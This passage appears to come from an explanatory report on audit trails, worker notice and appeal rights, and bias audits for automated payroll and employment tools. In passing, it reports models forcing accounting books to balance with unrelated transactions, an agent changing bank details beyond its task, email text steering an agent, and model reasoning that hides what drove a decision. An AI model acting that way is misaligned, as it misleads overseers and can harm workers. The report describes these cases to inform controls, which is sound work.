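Auditors also treat automated controls more leniently than human ones. Under the standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, an auditor who has tested a fully automated control once may rely on that result in later years if the company shows that the program has not changed and that the company controls who can change it. The reasoning is that a program does not make the occasional lapses a clerk does, which is a good assumption for an overtime formula but a poor one for a language model.

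Professional guidance puts the remaining responsibility on the individual accountant. Amendments to the international ethics code for accountants that took effect in December 2024 require accountants to determine whether it is appropriate to use a technology's output for their intended purpose. Relevant questions include whether anyone has tested the technology for that purpose and whether the accountant understands it well enough to explain the output. A payroll accountant who cannot answer these questions should not sign, even if the vendor is well known.

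### When an AI agent edits the records

A language-model agent is software that uses a model like the one behind ChatGPT to carry out multi-step tasks by operating other programs. An employer might ask one to collect timesheets, chase missing approvals, update addresses and start the payroll run. Such an agent weakens three assumptions behind the older controls.

Conventional software gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, version and settings, so an auditor can rerun an old payroll and compare the results. Language models often give different answers to the same input, even with their deliberate randomness switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with randomness off and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that servers process many customers' requests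 together, and the size of the group slightly changes the rounding. The researchers rewrote parts of the software and then got 1,000 identical answers. A company that runs its own model can therefore avoid the problem, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the supplier to fix it.

The log must contain what the agent produced and did, because it may not be possible to recreate it later. The simplest protection is to leave the arithmetic to an ordinary payroll program, whose calculations an auditor can repeat. The agent can gather the hours and pass them to that program, and the log then has to show the exact figures the agent passed on.

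A supplier may update a model without changing the product's name, and the agent's behaviour also depends on its written instructions, the programs it can use and the documents it retrieves. A changelog should cover the model and all of these. The employer should choose a fixed, dated version of the model if the supplier offers one, and before any change it should test the new set-up on a few hundred past payroll cases with known answers.

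Colorado's act helps by requiring vendors to tell employers about material updates within a reasonable time. These include changes to model parameters and default settings that are likely to affect the output. The duty applies only if the vendor marketed, configured or contracted the tool for consequential decisions. A company does not count as a vendor if its model ends up inside such a tool without its actual knowledge. The August draft would have required companies that build on another firm's covered tool to obtain that tool's documentation and pass it on, but an unannounced update by an upstream supplier could still affect payroll before the employer receives any notice.

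The most immediate problem is agents working under employees' logins. Suppose a payroll officer asks an agent to "fix the address mismatches" and it uses her account. It corrects 300 addresses and, after reading an old form, also replaces four bank accounts. The log will attribute all 304 changes to her, though she may not know about the bank account changes.

A vendor may also turn on an agent that nobody in payroll chose. Staney reports that in early December 2026 OpenAI turned on its Dots agents by default for enterprise customers and described them as able to "take on ongoing responsibilities". Employers should check which of their systems such an agent can reach through staff accounts.

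*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access control deals only with the data. The payroll officer's account could lawfully open the bank details, but the system did not check whether this task required changing them.

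The same book proposes an audit trail that runs from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation, decision and action to the effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents. The book describes its vocabulary as its own working terms, and an employer could adopt the idea without them. For payroll, each entry would need:

- the agent's own account name and the person on whose behalf it acted
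- the instruction it received, word for word
- the model version and the documents it read
- each program it operated, with the old and new value of every field it changed
- the person or rule that allowed the change

Agents can also defeat separation of duties without breaking any access rule. If the officer who prepares the payroll and the manager who approves it use the same agent, the log lists two people, but one model may have both prepared and checked the payroll. Two copies of the model are likely to misread an ambiguous timesheet in the same way. An employer can let an agent prepare a payroll, but a person should approve the payment from the original records, and the agent's account should have no power to release money.

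Text in an email can also steer an AI agent. If an agent reads the inbox and can edit payroll records, a fraudster who asks for a new bank account no longer has to fool a clerk. Phoning the employee to confirm the change therefore matters more once an agent handles the mail, and the system should block any bank change made without that call.

There is little public evidence on how accurately agents do this work, and most of it concerns bookkeeping. In *Can LLMs Do Accounting?*, the start-up Penrose had leading models from mid-2025 close the monthly books of a real software company. The best were more than 95 percent accurate in the early months, but small mistakes then carried over from month to month and grew. When the books did not match the bank statement, some models picked unrelated transactions to make the totals agree.

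Models have improved a great deal since then, so the accuracy figure is a poor guide to how an agent bought today would perform. How the models failed matters more for designing a payroll check. A matching total is poor evidence if the agent can choose the entries that produce it, so every entry should trace back to a timesheet, contract or approval that the agent did not write.

Even an agent that handles 99.5 percent of payroll entries correctly would make about 260 mistakes a year for 1,000 workers paid weekly, or about five in every pay run. If a run has 20 independent steps, each with the same success rate, all 20 go right only about 90 percent of the time. Before the money goes out, an employer can estimate its own agent's error rate with the random-sample check described earlier.

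### Tracing a five-dollar error

Even software that behaves consistently can underpay people for months. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, most hourly workers must receive one and a half times their regular rate for hours above 40 in a week. The regular rate includes most bonuses, but an employer may leave out discretionary ones. A bonus is discretionary if the employer made no earlier promise to pay it and decides near the end of the period whether to pay it and how much. A promised bonus for attendance or output must be included.

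Take a worker who earns $20 an hour, works 45 hours and receives a promised bonus of $90 for that week. The correct calculation is:

1. Straight pay for all hours is 45 × $20 = $900.
2. Adding the bonus gives $990, and dividing by 45 hours gives a regular rate of $22.
3. Straight pay already covers the overtime hours once, so the worker is owed an extra half of the regular rate for each of them: 5 × $11 = $55.
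4. Total pay is $990 + $55 = $1,045.

A system that leaves the bonus out of the overtime rate pays 40 × $20, plus 5 × $30, plus the $90 bonus, for a total of $1,040, which is $5 too little. If 1,000 workers each have 26 such weeks, the shortfall is $130,000, or $130 per worker. A court can double that amount unless the employer shows that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was complying.

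Few people would notice the error. The bonus appears on the pay slip, the overtime line shows time and a half, and the difference is less than half a percent of the week's pay. A report that flags only changes of more than 5 percent would not include it. If the error began with the first bonus, comparing this month's payroll with last month's would not reveal it either.

The error is visible in one field of the log, the regular rate, which reads $20.00 and should read $22.00. Federal recordkeeping rules already require employers to record this rate for each week with overtime, along with the amount and nature of any payment they excluded from it. An auditor can search for every week in which a worker had overtime and a bonus but the regular rate equalled the hourly wage. That search would return all 26,000 faulty weeks, plus any weeks with a truly discretionary bonus, which someone would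 have to separate out by reading the bonus plan.

Finding the cause takes more fields, because several different faults would produce the same $1,040.

| Possible cause | Field that reveals it | What the entry would show |
|---|---|---|
| The employer set up the bonus as discretionary | Settings, with author and date | The bonus code marked "exclude from regular rate" since the week it was created |
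| A vendor update changed the default | System version and changelog | The regular rate drops from $22 to $20 in the first week of a new version |
| The bonus data arrived late | Time of each input | Overtime calculated on Thursday, bonus imported on Friday |
| An agent misread the bonus plan | Agent's output and the documents it read | The agent labelled the bonus discretionary without opening the plan |

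An identical error for 1,000 people over 26 weeks also points to a stored setting or a fixed rule, because an agent that classified each bonus afresh would probably get some right. The reviewer and reason fields then show whether anyone approved that setting or rule, and how they understood the bonus.

The settings field should also name the wage law that the system applied. California's Supreme Court held in 2018, in *Alvarado v. Dart Container*, that employers must spread a flat-sum bonus over the non-overtime hours only and pay one and a half times the result for each overtime hour. If the $90 were a flat-sum attendance bonus in California, the worker would be owed $1,056.88. A system that correctly applied the federal formula would underpay her by $11.88.

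Once the employer knows the cause and the first affected week, it can calculate what it owes each person, including those who have left. It should log the correction as a new entry for each worker and week, with the old rate, the new rate, the amount paid and the name of the person who approved it. Changing the setting would fix the next payroll, but without these entries a later auditor would find 26 weeks of underpayment and no record that the employer had paid what it owed.

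## Explaining decisions and handling corrections and appeals

Workers rarely see their employer's log. They learn of an automated decision from a notice, if they receive one, and find out more only by asking. The table shows what the main laws entitle them to at each stage, once those laws apply.

| Stage | Colorado (SB 26-189) | California (privacy regulations) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
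| Before use | Notice that the employer uses a covered tool | Notice of purpose, data, human role and opt-out | GDPR: when the employer collects the data. Platform workers: by the first working day |
| Outcome and reasons | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | On request | Platform workers: written reasons by the day a suspension or dismissal takes effect |
| More information | 15 days after a request | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | GDPR: one month, or three with an extension |
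| Human review | Employer confirms the request in 10 days and finishes in 45 | Only if the employer offers an appeal in place of the opt-out | GDPR: on request, for solely automated decisions. Platform workers: reply within two weeks |

### Notice before use

Colorado requires little of employers at this stage. The law firm Proskauer quotes the statute as requiring "clear and conspicuous notice" that the employer "used or will use" a covered tool in a decision affecting the person. The notice must also explain how to get more information, according to IRMI's *Colorado Automated Decision Making Law Deployer Obligations*. It does not have to describe the data the tool uses.

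California's notice is much more detailed. According to National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*, it covers the tool's purpose, the types of personal information it uses, any human role in the decision, and how to opt out or which exception applies. Independent contractors, whom Colorado excludes, also receive it.

The exceptions remove much of the opt-out. An employer does not have to offer one if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It also does not have to offer one for a tool that only assesses whether to hire someone, or that it uses only to assign work or set pay, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Under these regulations, software could therefore set a Californian worker's pay with no opt-out, no appeal and no human review before or after.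 An employer that relies on this exception must be able to show that the tool works, which would be hard if the tool counts parental leave as low output.

From 1 October 2027, Connecticut will require written notice before a decision. Fox Rothschild's *Connecticut’s New AI Law* (2026) lists six items for the notice, including the tool's trade name, the categories of data and how the tool will assess them, and where the data come from. The duty applies only if the tool's output is a "substantial factor", meaning one that meaningfully alters the outcome.

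In the EU, the GDPR requires employers to disclose solely automated decisions, and the logic behind them, when they collect the data. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require employers to tell workers and their representatives before putting a high-risk system into use at work.

A notice before use helps most when it names the data the tool uses. If the payroll clerk had known that the tool read her time records, she could have mentioned her leave before the pay round. Colorado's minimum notice would not have prompted her to mention it.

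### The outcome and the reasons for it

After an adverse outcome, a Colorado employer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it, a simple way to request more information, and an explanation of their rights. Refusing a raise probably counts as an adverse outcome because it denies compensation. It is less clear whether giving someone a smaller raise than a colleague counts.

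The statute leaves open how specific the reasons must be. Colorado Department of Law answered this in its August draft with examples, which employers should compare with the adopted text before they copy them into a template. Under the draft, an employer would have to:

- describe what the tool did and what any human reviewers did
- give the principal reasons, without broad or vague language
- disclose the person's score, and the personal data behind it, if a score was a principal reason
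- identify any inference the decision rested on, and the data that produced it
- name any fact that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580
- explain what was missing, if the refusal resulted from incomplete information

A reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. A statement that the employer relied on an applicant's credit score and length of employment would be enough, as would one that cited "health condition information". The last example sets a low standard, because an applicant with two conditions could not tell which one had counted against her or whether the record of it was correct.

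The draft was stricter about employers that do not understand their own tools, and would put an employer in breach if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for an output. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concluded that a tool is unusable for Colorado employment decisions if its vendor cannot supply the reasons behind an individual output.

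The October draft came with a letter promising that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that the promise does not bind the attorney general and does not define those words. He asked for a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules.

Under SB 947, the worker gets information sooner but learns less. When the employer announces the decision, it discloses its reliance on the system and the human check, but not the reason for the decision. The worker has to request a description of the data and work out the rest herself.

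Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive gives the strongest right to reasons. Platform workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must name a contact person who can discuss the facts with them. For the most serious decisions, including suspending an account, ending a contract or refusing to pay for completed work, the platform must send written reasons without waiting for a request.

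Article 86 of the AI Act will cover a wider range of workers from December 2027. It gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a human made on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so a manager's real involvement does not remove it, whereas under the GDPR it can. The person has to ask for the explanation, and the decision must have significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no deadline for the explanation, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

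### Two notices for one refused raise

Suppose the payroll clerk works in Colorado, and in 2027 the tool proposes no raise for her at all. Her manager approves the proposal. The employer might write:

> Thank you for your hard work this year. After a careful review of several factors, and in line with our compensation policy, we cannot offer you a salary increase this cycle. We use modern tools to support fair and consistent decisions, and a manager reviewed the result. You can contact your manager with any questions.

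Alternatively, it might write:

> On 1 February 2027 we decided not to raise your salary this year. It will stay at $52,000 from 1 March. An automated system scored your performance at 54 out of 100 and recommended no raise. Your manager saw both and approved the recommendation without changes. The main reason was that your recorded output was zero in every month from March to June 2026. The system took this figure from our payroll software and inferred that your performance had fallen. You can ask for the personal data we used and have errors corrected. You can also ask for a person to review this decision. You can do this through the link below at any time, or by calling the personnel office. The link also gives the system's name, version and vendor, and the types and sources of data it used.

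The polite notice fails the Colorado standard. It gives the outcome but describes the automated system only as "modern tools", offers the company's own policy as the reason, and omits the clerk's rights, so she has nothing to dispute.

The longer notice should pass. It states the decision, its effective date, the roles of the tool and the manager, the score, the inference, and how she can respond. She can answer that she was on parental leave. The employer did not disclose the formula or weights, so its vendor's trade secrets are safe.

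The longer notice is also riskier for the employer, because it puts in writing that the employer may have counted leave under the Family and Medical Leave Act against a worker, which federal rules forbid. Some employers will be tempted to send a vaguer notice. They would do better to draft the reason before making the decision final, when anyone who knew about the leave would have noticed the mistake.

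### Meaningful information and trade secrets

In its judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice explained what the GDPR requires. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy enough. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, how it had reached that result. Austrian authorities ordered the agency to tell her, and a dispute followed over whether it had told her enough.

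The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this means a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not use either to contest the decision. The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result.

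Such an explanation could be one sentence telling the clerk that without the months from March to June, her score would have been 78 and the system would have recommended 3 percent. A general description of how the tool measures performance would not meet the test, because it would not tell her what happened to her own data.

Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrecy, and Austrian law normally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. A vendor's confidentiality clause therefore cannot determine what the person may see, and an employer should ensure its contract lets it give the details to a regulator.

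This right applies to decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, so an employer whose managers really make the decisions can often avoid it. The ordinary right to access one's personal data applies whether or not Article 22 does.

In 2017 an American federal court dealt with secrecy differently in a case about Houston's school district, which judged teachers partly by scores from the software company SAS and used low scores as grounds for dismissal. The scores estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. SAS kept its method secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The district also conceded that it could not correct one teacher's score without a new analysis that could change everyone else's.

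The judge rejected several of the teachers' claims but let their constitutional due process claim go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check whether the scores were right. He did not order SAS to reveal its method, reasoning that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it and leave the trade secret intact. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

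The European approach lets a regulator inspect the tool while the employer can keep using it. Under the Houston approach, the vendor keeps the tool's workings secret but the employer may have to stop using it, which gives employers a reason to insist on checkable scores before buying. However, due process binds only public employers, so a private company's staff in Houston could not have brought the same claim.

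### When the stated reason is not the real one

A notice can be clear and specific but still give the wrong reason for a decision. If a tool adds up points under a fixed rule, the employer can find the reason in the calculation. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs, and the employer then needs some method to find out which of them mattered.

Feature attribution, the usual way to explain a decision, gives each input a share of the result, such as "low output: minus 1.5 points". SHAP, a popular version, adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages those changes over every possible order.

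Suppose two tools normally propose a 3 percent raise. Tool A proposes no raise if a worker's output and attendance are both low, and Tool B proposes none if either is low. Neither tool proposes a raise for a worker who is low on both. The table shows how SHAP would calculate the share of the lost raise due to low output, compared with a worker who is low on neither.

| Order in which SHAP adds the inputs | Effect of low output in Tool A | Effect of low output in Tool B |
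|---|---|---|
| Output, then attendance | 0 | −3 |
| Attendance, then output | −3 | 0 |
| Average | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Low attendance gets −1.5 in both tools as well, so the two explanations are identical. But a worker who proves that her attendance record is wrong would get the full raise from Tool A and still nothing from Tool B. The explanation's arithmetic is correct, but it does not show whether a correction would help her. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved more broadly that, for reasonably flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how the model behaves.

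Counterfactual statements, such as "with a score of 60 you would have received a raise", answer the worker's question directly and are the kind of information the Court of Justice had in mind. An employer can check one by changing the data and running the tool again. Their weakness is that the employer can choose which one to report. For the worker with low output and low attendance, Tool A has two equally short counterfactuals, one about each, and the employer could report only the one she is less likely to dispute. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to choose from.

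Language models are worse at producing these statements. Harry Mayne and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models to alter an input so that their own prediction would change. The models usually succeeded, but with far larger changes than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they typically made edits too small to alter the prediction. A worker who made only the changes suggested in such an answer could be refused again.

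A language model's explanation of its answer can also omit the factor that determined it. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent.

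Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found the same problem in hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). When they added realistic details such as a company's name and culture, leading models' interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. An employer that copied that reasoning into its rejection notices would have given many applicants a false explanation.

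Newer models may give false explanations less often, and the rates vary widely. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and counted how often a model gave contradictory answers and justified both. GPT-4o mini did this for 13 percent of the pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, for 0.04 percent. But contradictions are easier to spot than other false explanations, and this test would not detect a consistent bias in hiring.

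An employer can test a reason before sending it. For the clerk, it would remove the months of leave from the input, keep everything else the same and run the tool again, many times if the tool is a language model whose answers vary. If the recommendation moves from nothing to 3 percent in nearly every run, the recorded output did drive the result. The rerun has to use the version of the tool that was used for the decision. It explains only the tool's recommendation, so the employer still has to ask the manager why he approved the proposal.

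### Seeing and correcting the data

Under the GDPR, any worker can ask for a copy of her personal data, whether or not software made the decision, and can have inaccurate data corrected. California gives similar rights. Its new regulations also entitle people to an explanation, on request, of how the software processed their information to produce a specific output and how the business used that output.

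In Colorado, a person who receives an adverse decision can request the data used to make it and correct any factual errors. Staney reports that the adopted rules give the employer 15 days to answer a request for more information about the tool, whereas the August draft would have required an immediate answer online.

Correction rights suit errors such as a wrong date or somebody else's criminal record. They suit the clerk's case less well because each figure about her was accurate, including the one showing that she processed nothing from March to June. The tool drew the wrong inference from that figure, so an employer may reply that it has nothing to correct. The GDPR also lets people have incomplete data completed, which she could do by having a note about her leave added. In Colorado, she would do better to ask for a human review.

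Correcting a record does not by itself change the decision based on it, so a worker who asks for a correction should also ask, in the same message, for the employer to decide again.

Applicants are in a weaker position, because they may not know that a vendor holds a score on them. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring-software company Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026. Eightfold rates applicants from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed in a job. The plaintiffs claim that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that governs credit and background checks. If they are right, an employer would need an applicant's permission to obtain the score and would have to show it to her before rejecting her. Eightfold would have to investigate disputed information, normally within 30 days.

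Whether the act covers Eightfold depends largely on what the company does with data. The act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathers information from outside the application. The company has replied that it works with data that candidates submit or its customers provide, which would make it more like a software supplier than a background-check agency. The federal consumer finance regulator published guidance in 2024 that supported a broad reading of the act, but withdrew it in May 2025. No appeals court appears to have ruled on this yet.

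The case also matters for Colorado notices. In one of the August draft's examples, an employer uses a tool that draws on a consumer report to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The employer sends the other 77 the notices that the federal act requires. If it adds the information about the tool and the applicants' rights to those notices, it need not send separate Colorado disclosures.

### Asking for a second human look

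Colorado employers must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define, as ColoradoBiz noted. The adopted rules require employers to support a refusal with specific evidence. According to National Law Review, the rules list four factors to consider: the potential harm to the person, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff.

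Refusing the clerk a review would be hard to defend, because a 45-minute review by someone paid $50 an hour costs about $38, while a 3 percent raise on $52,000 is worth $1,560 a year. A firm that rejects 5,000 applicants seems to have a better argument, since reviewing all of them would take 3,750 hours. But it only has to review those who ask. If 4 percent ask, the reviews would take 150 hours, and the employer's evidence should be based on that figure.

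According to Staney, the adopted deadlines are 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review. If the employer sends its notice on day 30 and the worker replies at once, she may wait until day 75 for an answer. That wait is tolerable for a raise, which the employer can backdate, but a dismissed worker could go more than two months without pay. Employers should give dismissals priority, and can shorten the wait by sending the notice with the decision.

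The worker should send her evidence with her request for a review. Under the August draft, an employer did not have to accept new information until the person asked for a review, so a letter that only explained the leave might have achieved nothing.

The Platform Work Directive sets a shorter deadline and requires more. The platform must answer a worker's request for review within two weeks, with a precise and substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where this is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions, if necessary by changing the system or ceasing to use it.

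None of the American laws described here imposes that last duty, but an employer has good reason to adopt it. If the tool counted the clerk's leave as low output, it probably did the same for everyone else who took leave in that pay round, and most of them will not have appealed. The employer can search the log for other workers with months of zero output and check their raises too.

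## Auditing employment decisions for discrimination

Reviews and appeals deal with one person at a time, so they can miss discrimination that appears only across many decisions. Suppose a résumé screener rejects everyone who scores below 72, and a woman scores 71. A reviewer may read her résumé and find the score reasonable, then think the same about the next rejected woman. If the screener rejects women much more often than men, the employer may be breaking the law even though each rejection looks defensible and nobody meant to discriminate.

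American lawyers call this disparate impact, and the EU equivalent is indirect discrimination. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* explains that under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against job discrimination, an employer whose tool has a disparate impact must show that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, an applicant can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer equally well and harm the group less, but that the employer refuses to adopt.

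### Choosing what to compare

The auditor starts by choosing which stage of the decision to test. Hiring usually has several stages, such as screening, interview and offer, and a balanced final result can hide a screener that favours men if managers later favour the women who got through. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step in the process. An audit should therefore test the tool's output separately from the final decision, which is possible only if the log stores both.

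The choice of groups matters because averages can hide disparities within a group. A tool may treat women and Black applicants fairly on average but reject Black women more often than anyone else. Federal law also protects workers aged 40 and over and people with disabilities, but many employers have no disability data to test.

The audit period has to be long enough to include a useful number of decisions, but it should not span a major update to the screening tool. If the vendor rebuilt the tool in June, a full-year audit would average the results of two different tools.

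An audit should compare people who competed for the same thing under the same rules. For hiring, these are usually the applicants for one type of job. For dismissals, they are all the workers the tool monitored, because an audit of flagged workers alone cannot show whether the tool flags one group too often.

### Calculating the gap

If the screener selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women for interview, the selection rates are 30 and 20 percent. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate, so for women it is 20 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.67.

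US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of disparate impact. The result here is below that line, but the rule takes no account of chance. A significance test does, in three steps:

1. If sex made no difference, both groups would share one selection rate. The best estimate of it is 100 of 400, or 25 percent.
2. With that rate, chance alone would produce a typical gap between two groups of 200 of √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. This is the standard error.
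3. The actual gap is 10 points. Dividing it by the standard error gives z = 2.3.

A fair process would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 2 percent of the time. In 1977 the Supreme Court suggested that chance is a doubtful explanation for a difference of more than two or three standard deviations, and many experts use 1.96 standard deviations as the cut-off. The gap is therefore large and unlikely to be due to chance, although the test cannot identify the cause.

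The two measures can disagree, as the table shows.

| Situation | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked case | 60 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| A small employer | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| A very large employer | 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,800 of 10,000 | 0.93 | 3.1 |
| The worked case, with sex unknown for a random half of applicants | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | 1.6 |

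The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but it would have passed with a ratio of 0.83 if it had picked one more woman. The very large employer passes the rule, but chance is a poor explanation for its gap, which meant that about 200 fewer women got an interview. An auditor should report both measures along with the number of people affected.

The impact ratio can also mislead for harmful outcomes such as dismissal. If an employer dismisses 4 percent of Black workers and 2 percent of white workers, it keeps 96 and 98 percent of them. The ratio of those retention rates is 0.98, which is close to parity, even though Black workers are dismissed at twice the rate of white workers. Auditors should compare the dismissal rates instead.

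### Small groups and missing data

Splitting applicants by both race and sex quickly produces very small groups. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which sets rules for bias audits, gives an example in which a tool selected seven of 17 Native American women. Their selection rate was 0.79 times that of the most successful group, and one more selection would have raised this ratio to 0.90. The example has 14 combined groups. If an auditor tested 13 of them against the most successful one, and the tests were independent, there would be roughly an even chance of finding at least one "significant" gap in a completely fair tool.

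Missing data can distort the results more than small numbers can, because people who decline to state their sex or race may differ from those who answer. Suppose another 80 people applied in the worked case without stating their sex, and the tool selected 20 of them. If all 20 were men and the other 60 were women, the impact ratio for women would fall to 0.42. If all 20 were women and the other 60 were men, women would have the higher selection rate. Neither extreme is likely, but someone who saw only the published ratio of 0.67 would not know how much it could change with the missing answers.

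### Explaining a gap

A gap that is too large for chance may still have an innocent cause. Suppose the 400 people in the worked case applied for two jobs:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll analyst | 56 of 160 | 28 of 80 | 35 percent |
| Office assistant | 4 of 40 | 12 of 120 | 10 percent |

Men and women had the same chance of selection for each job, and the whole gap arose because more women applied for the job with fewer places. The auditor should still ask why they did. If the employer's software showed the analyst vacancy mainly to men, the discrimination happened before people applied.

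Some explanations for a disparity are themselves discriminatory. An employer might find that the gap between women's and men's scores disappears when it compares people with the same performance rating. But if the rating counted parental leave as low output, as it did for the payroll clerk, adjusting for it would only hide the discrimination. Tools can also rely on proxies, which are neutral-looking facts that track a protected trait. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) gives graduation year, zip code and continuous employment as examples. Illinois's HB 3773 expressly forbids using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

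### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) made this kind of calculation compulsory for tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before use
- publish a summary of the results, and the date it began using the tool, on its website
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess
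- disclose the type and source of the data and its retention policy, either online or within 30 days of a written request

Penalties are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The auditor must calculate impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of them. The audit does not have to cover age, the subject of the leading American lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*. The audit must use records of real decisions if there are enough of them, and may use test data if there are not. It must also report how many people were left out of the calculations because their sex or race was unknown. The auditor may exclude a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, though in one of the city's examples a group of four people is too large to exclude.

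For tools that give scores, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can miss disparities among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, shows more gaps in the rules. An employer does not have to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Auditors may pool the records of several employers that hired for different kinds of jobs, which can hide a disparity at one of them. The department bars auditors from guessing people's race or sex from other data, which avoids one source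 of error but leaves more people in the unknown category. The rules do not cover tools that search résumé banks or invite people to apply, so a list like the one at Jobindex, which recommends people who have not applied, would need no audit.

### Few audits, and no way to know why

Five months after enforcement began, Wright, Muenster and colleagues sent 155 students to look for evidence of compliance. They found that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates (*Null Compliance*, 2024). In a later search, Metaxa and co-authors (2025) found 116 public audits up to early November 2024.

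These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Local Law 144 generally does not apply where managers, not the tool, play the main part in the decision, as Fisher Phillips points out, and each employer judges for itself whether they do. Two employers can therefore use the same tool on similar applicants and have different legal duties. The city keeps no register of tools or audits, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge an employer's judgment that the law does not apply. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has judged that the law does not apply, or is breaking it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

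Employers also have a reason to stay outside the law. The study puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while a published audit that shows a low ratio could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination suit. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but they don't show whether the tools were fair or employers with worse results kept them private. Some employers responded to the law by avoiding the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

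### Enforcement after the comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The department received only two complaints about these tools during that period, Hoodline (2026) reports. The city's telephone line was one likely reason. The comptroller's staff made test calls, and 75 percent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

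The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how employers posted results. All 32 had already published audits, so the review covered employers that were at least trying to comply and could not measure how many other employers should have published one but had not.

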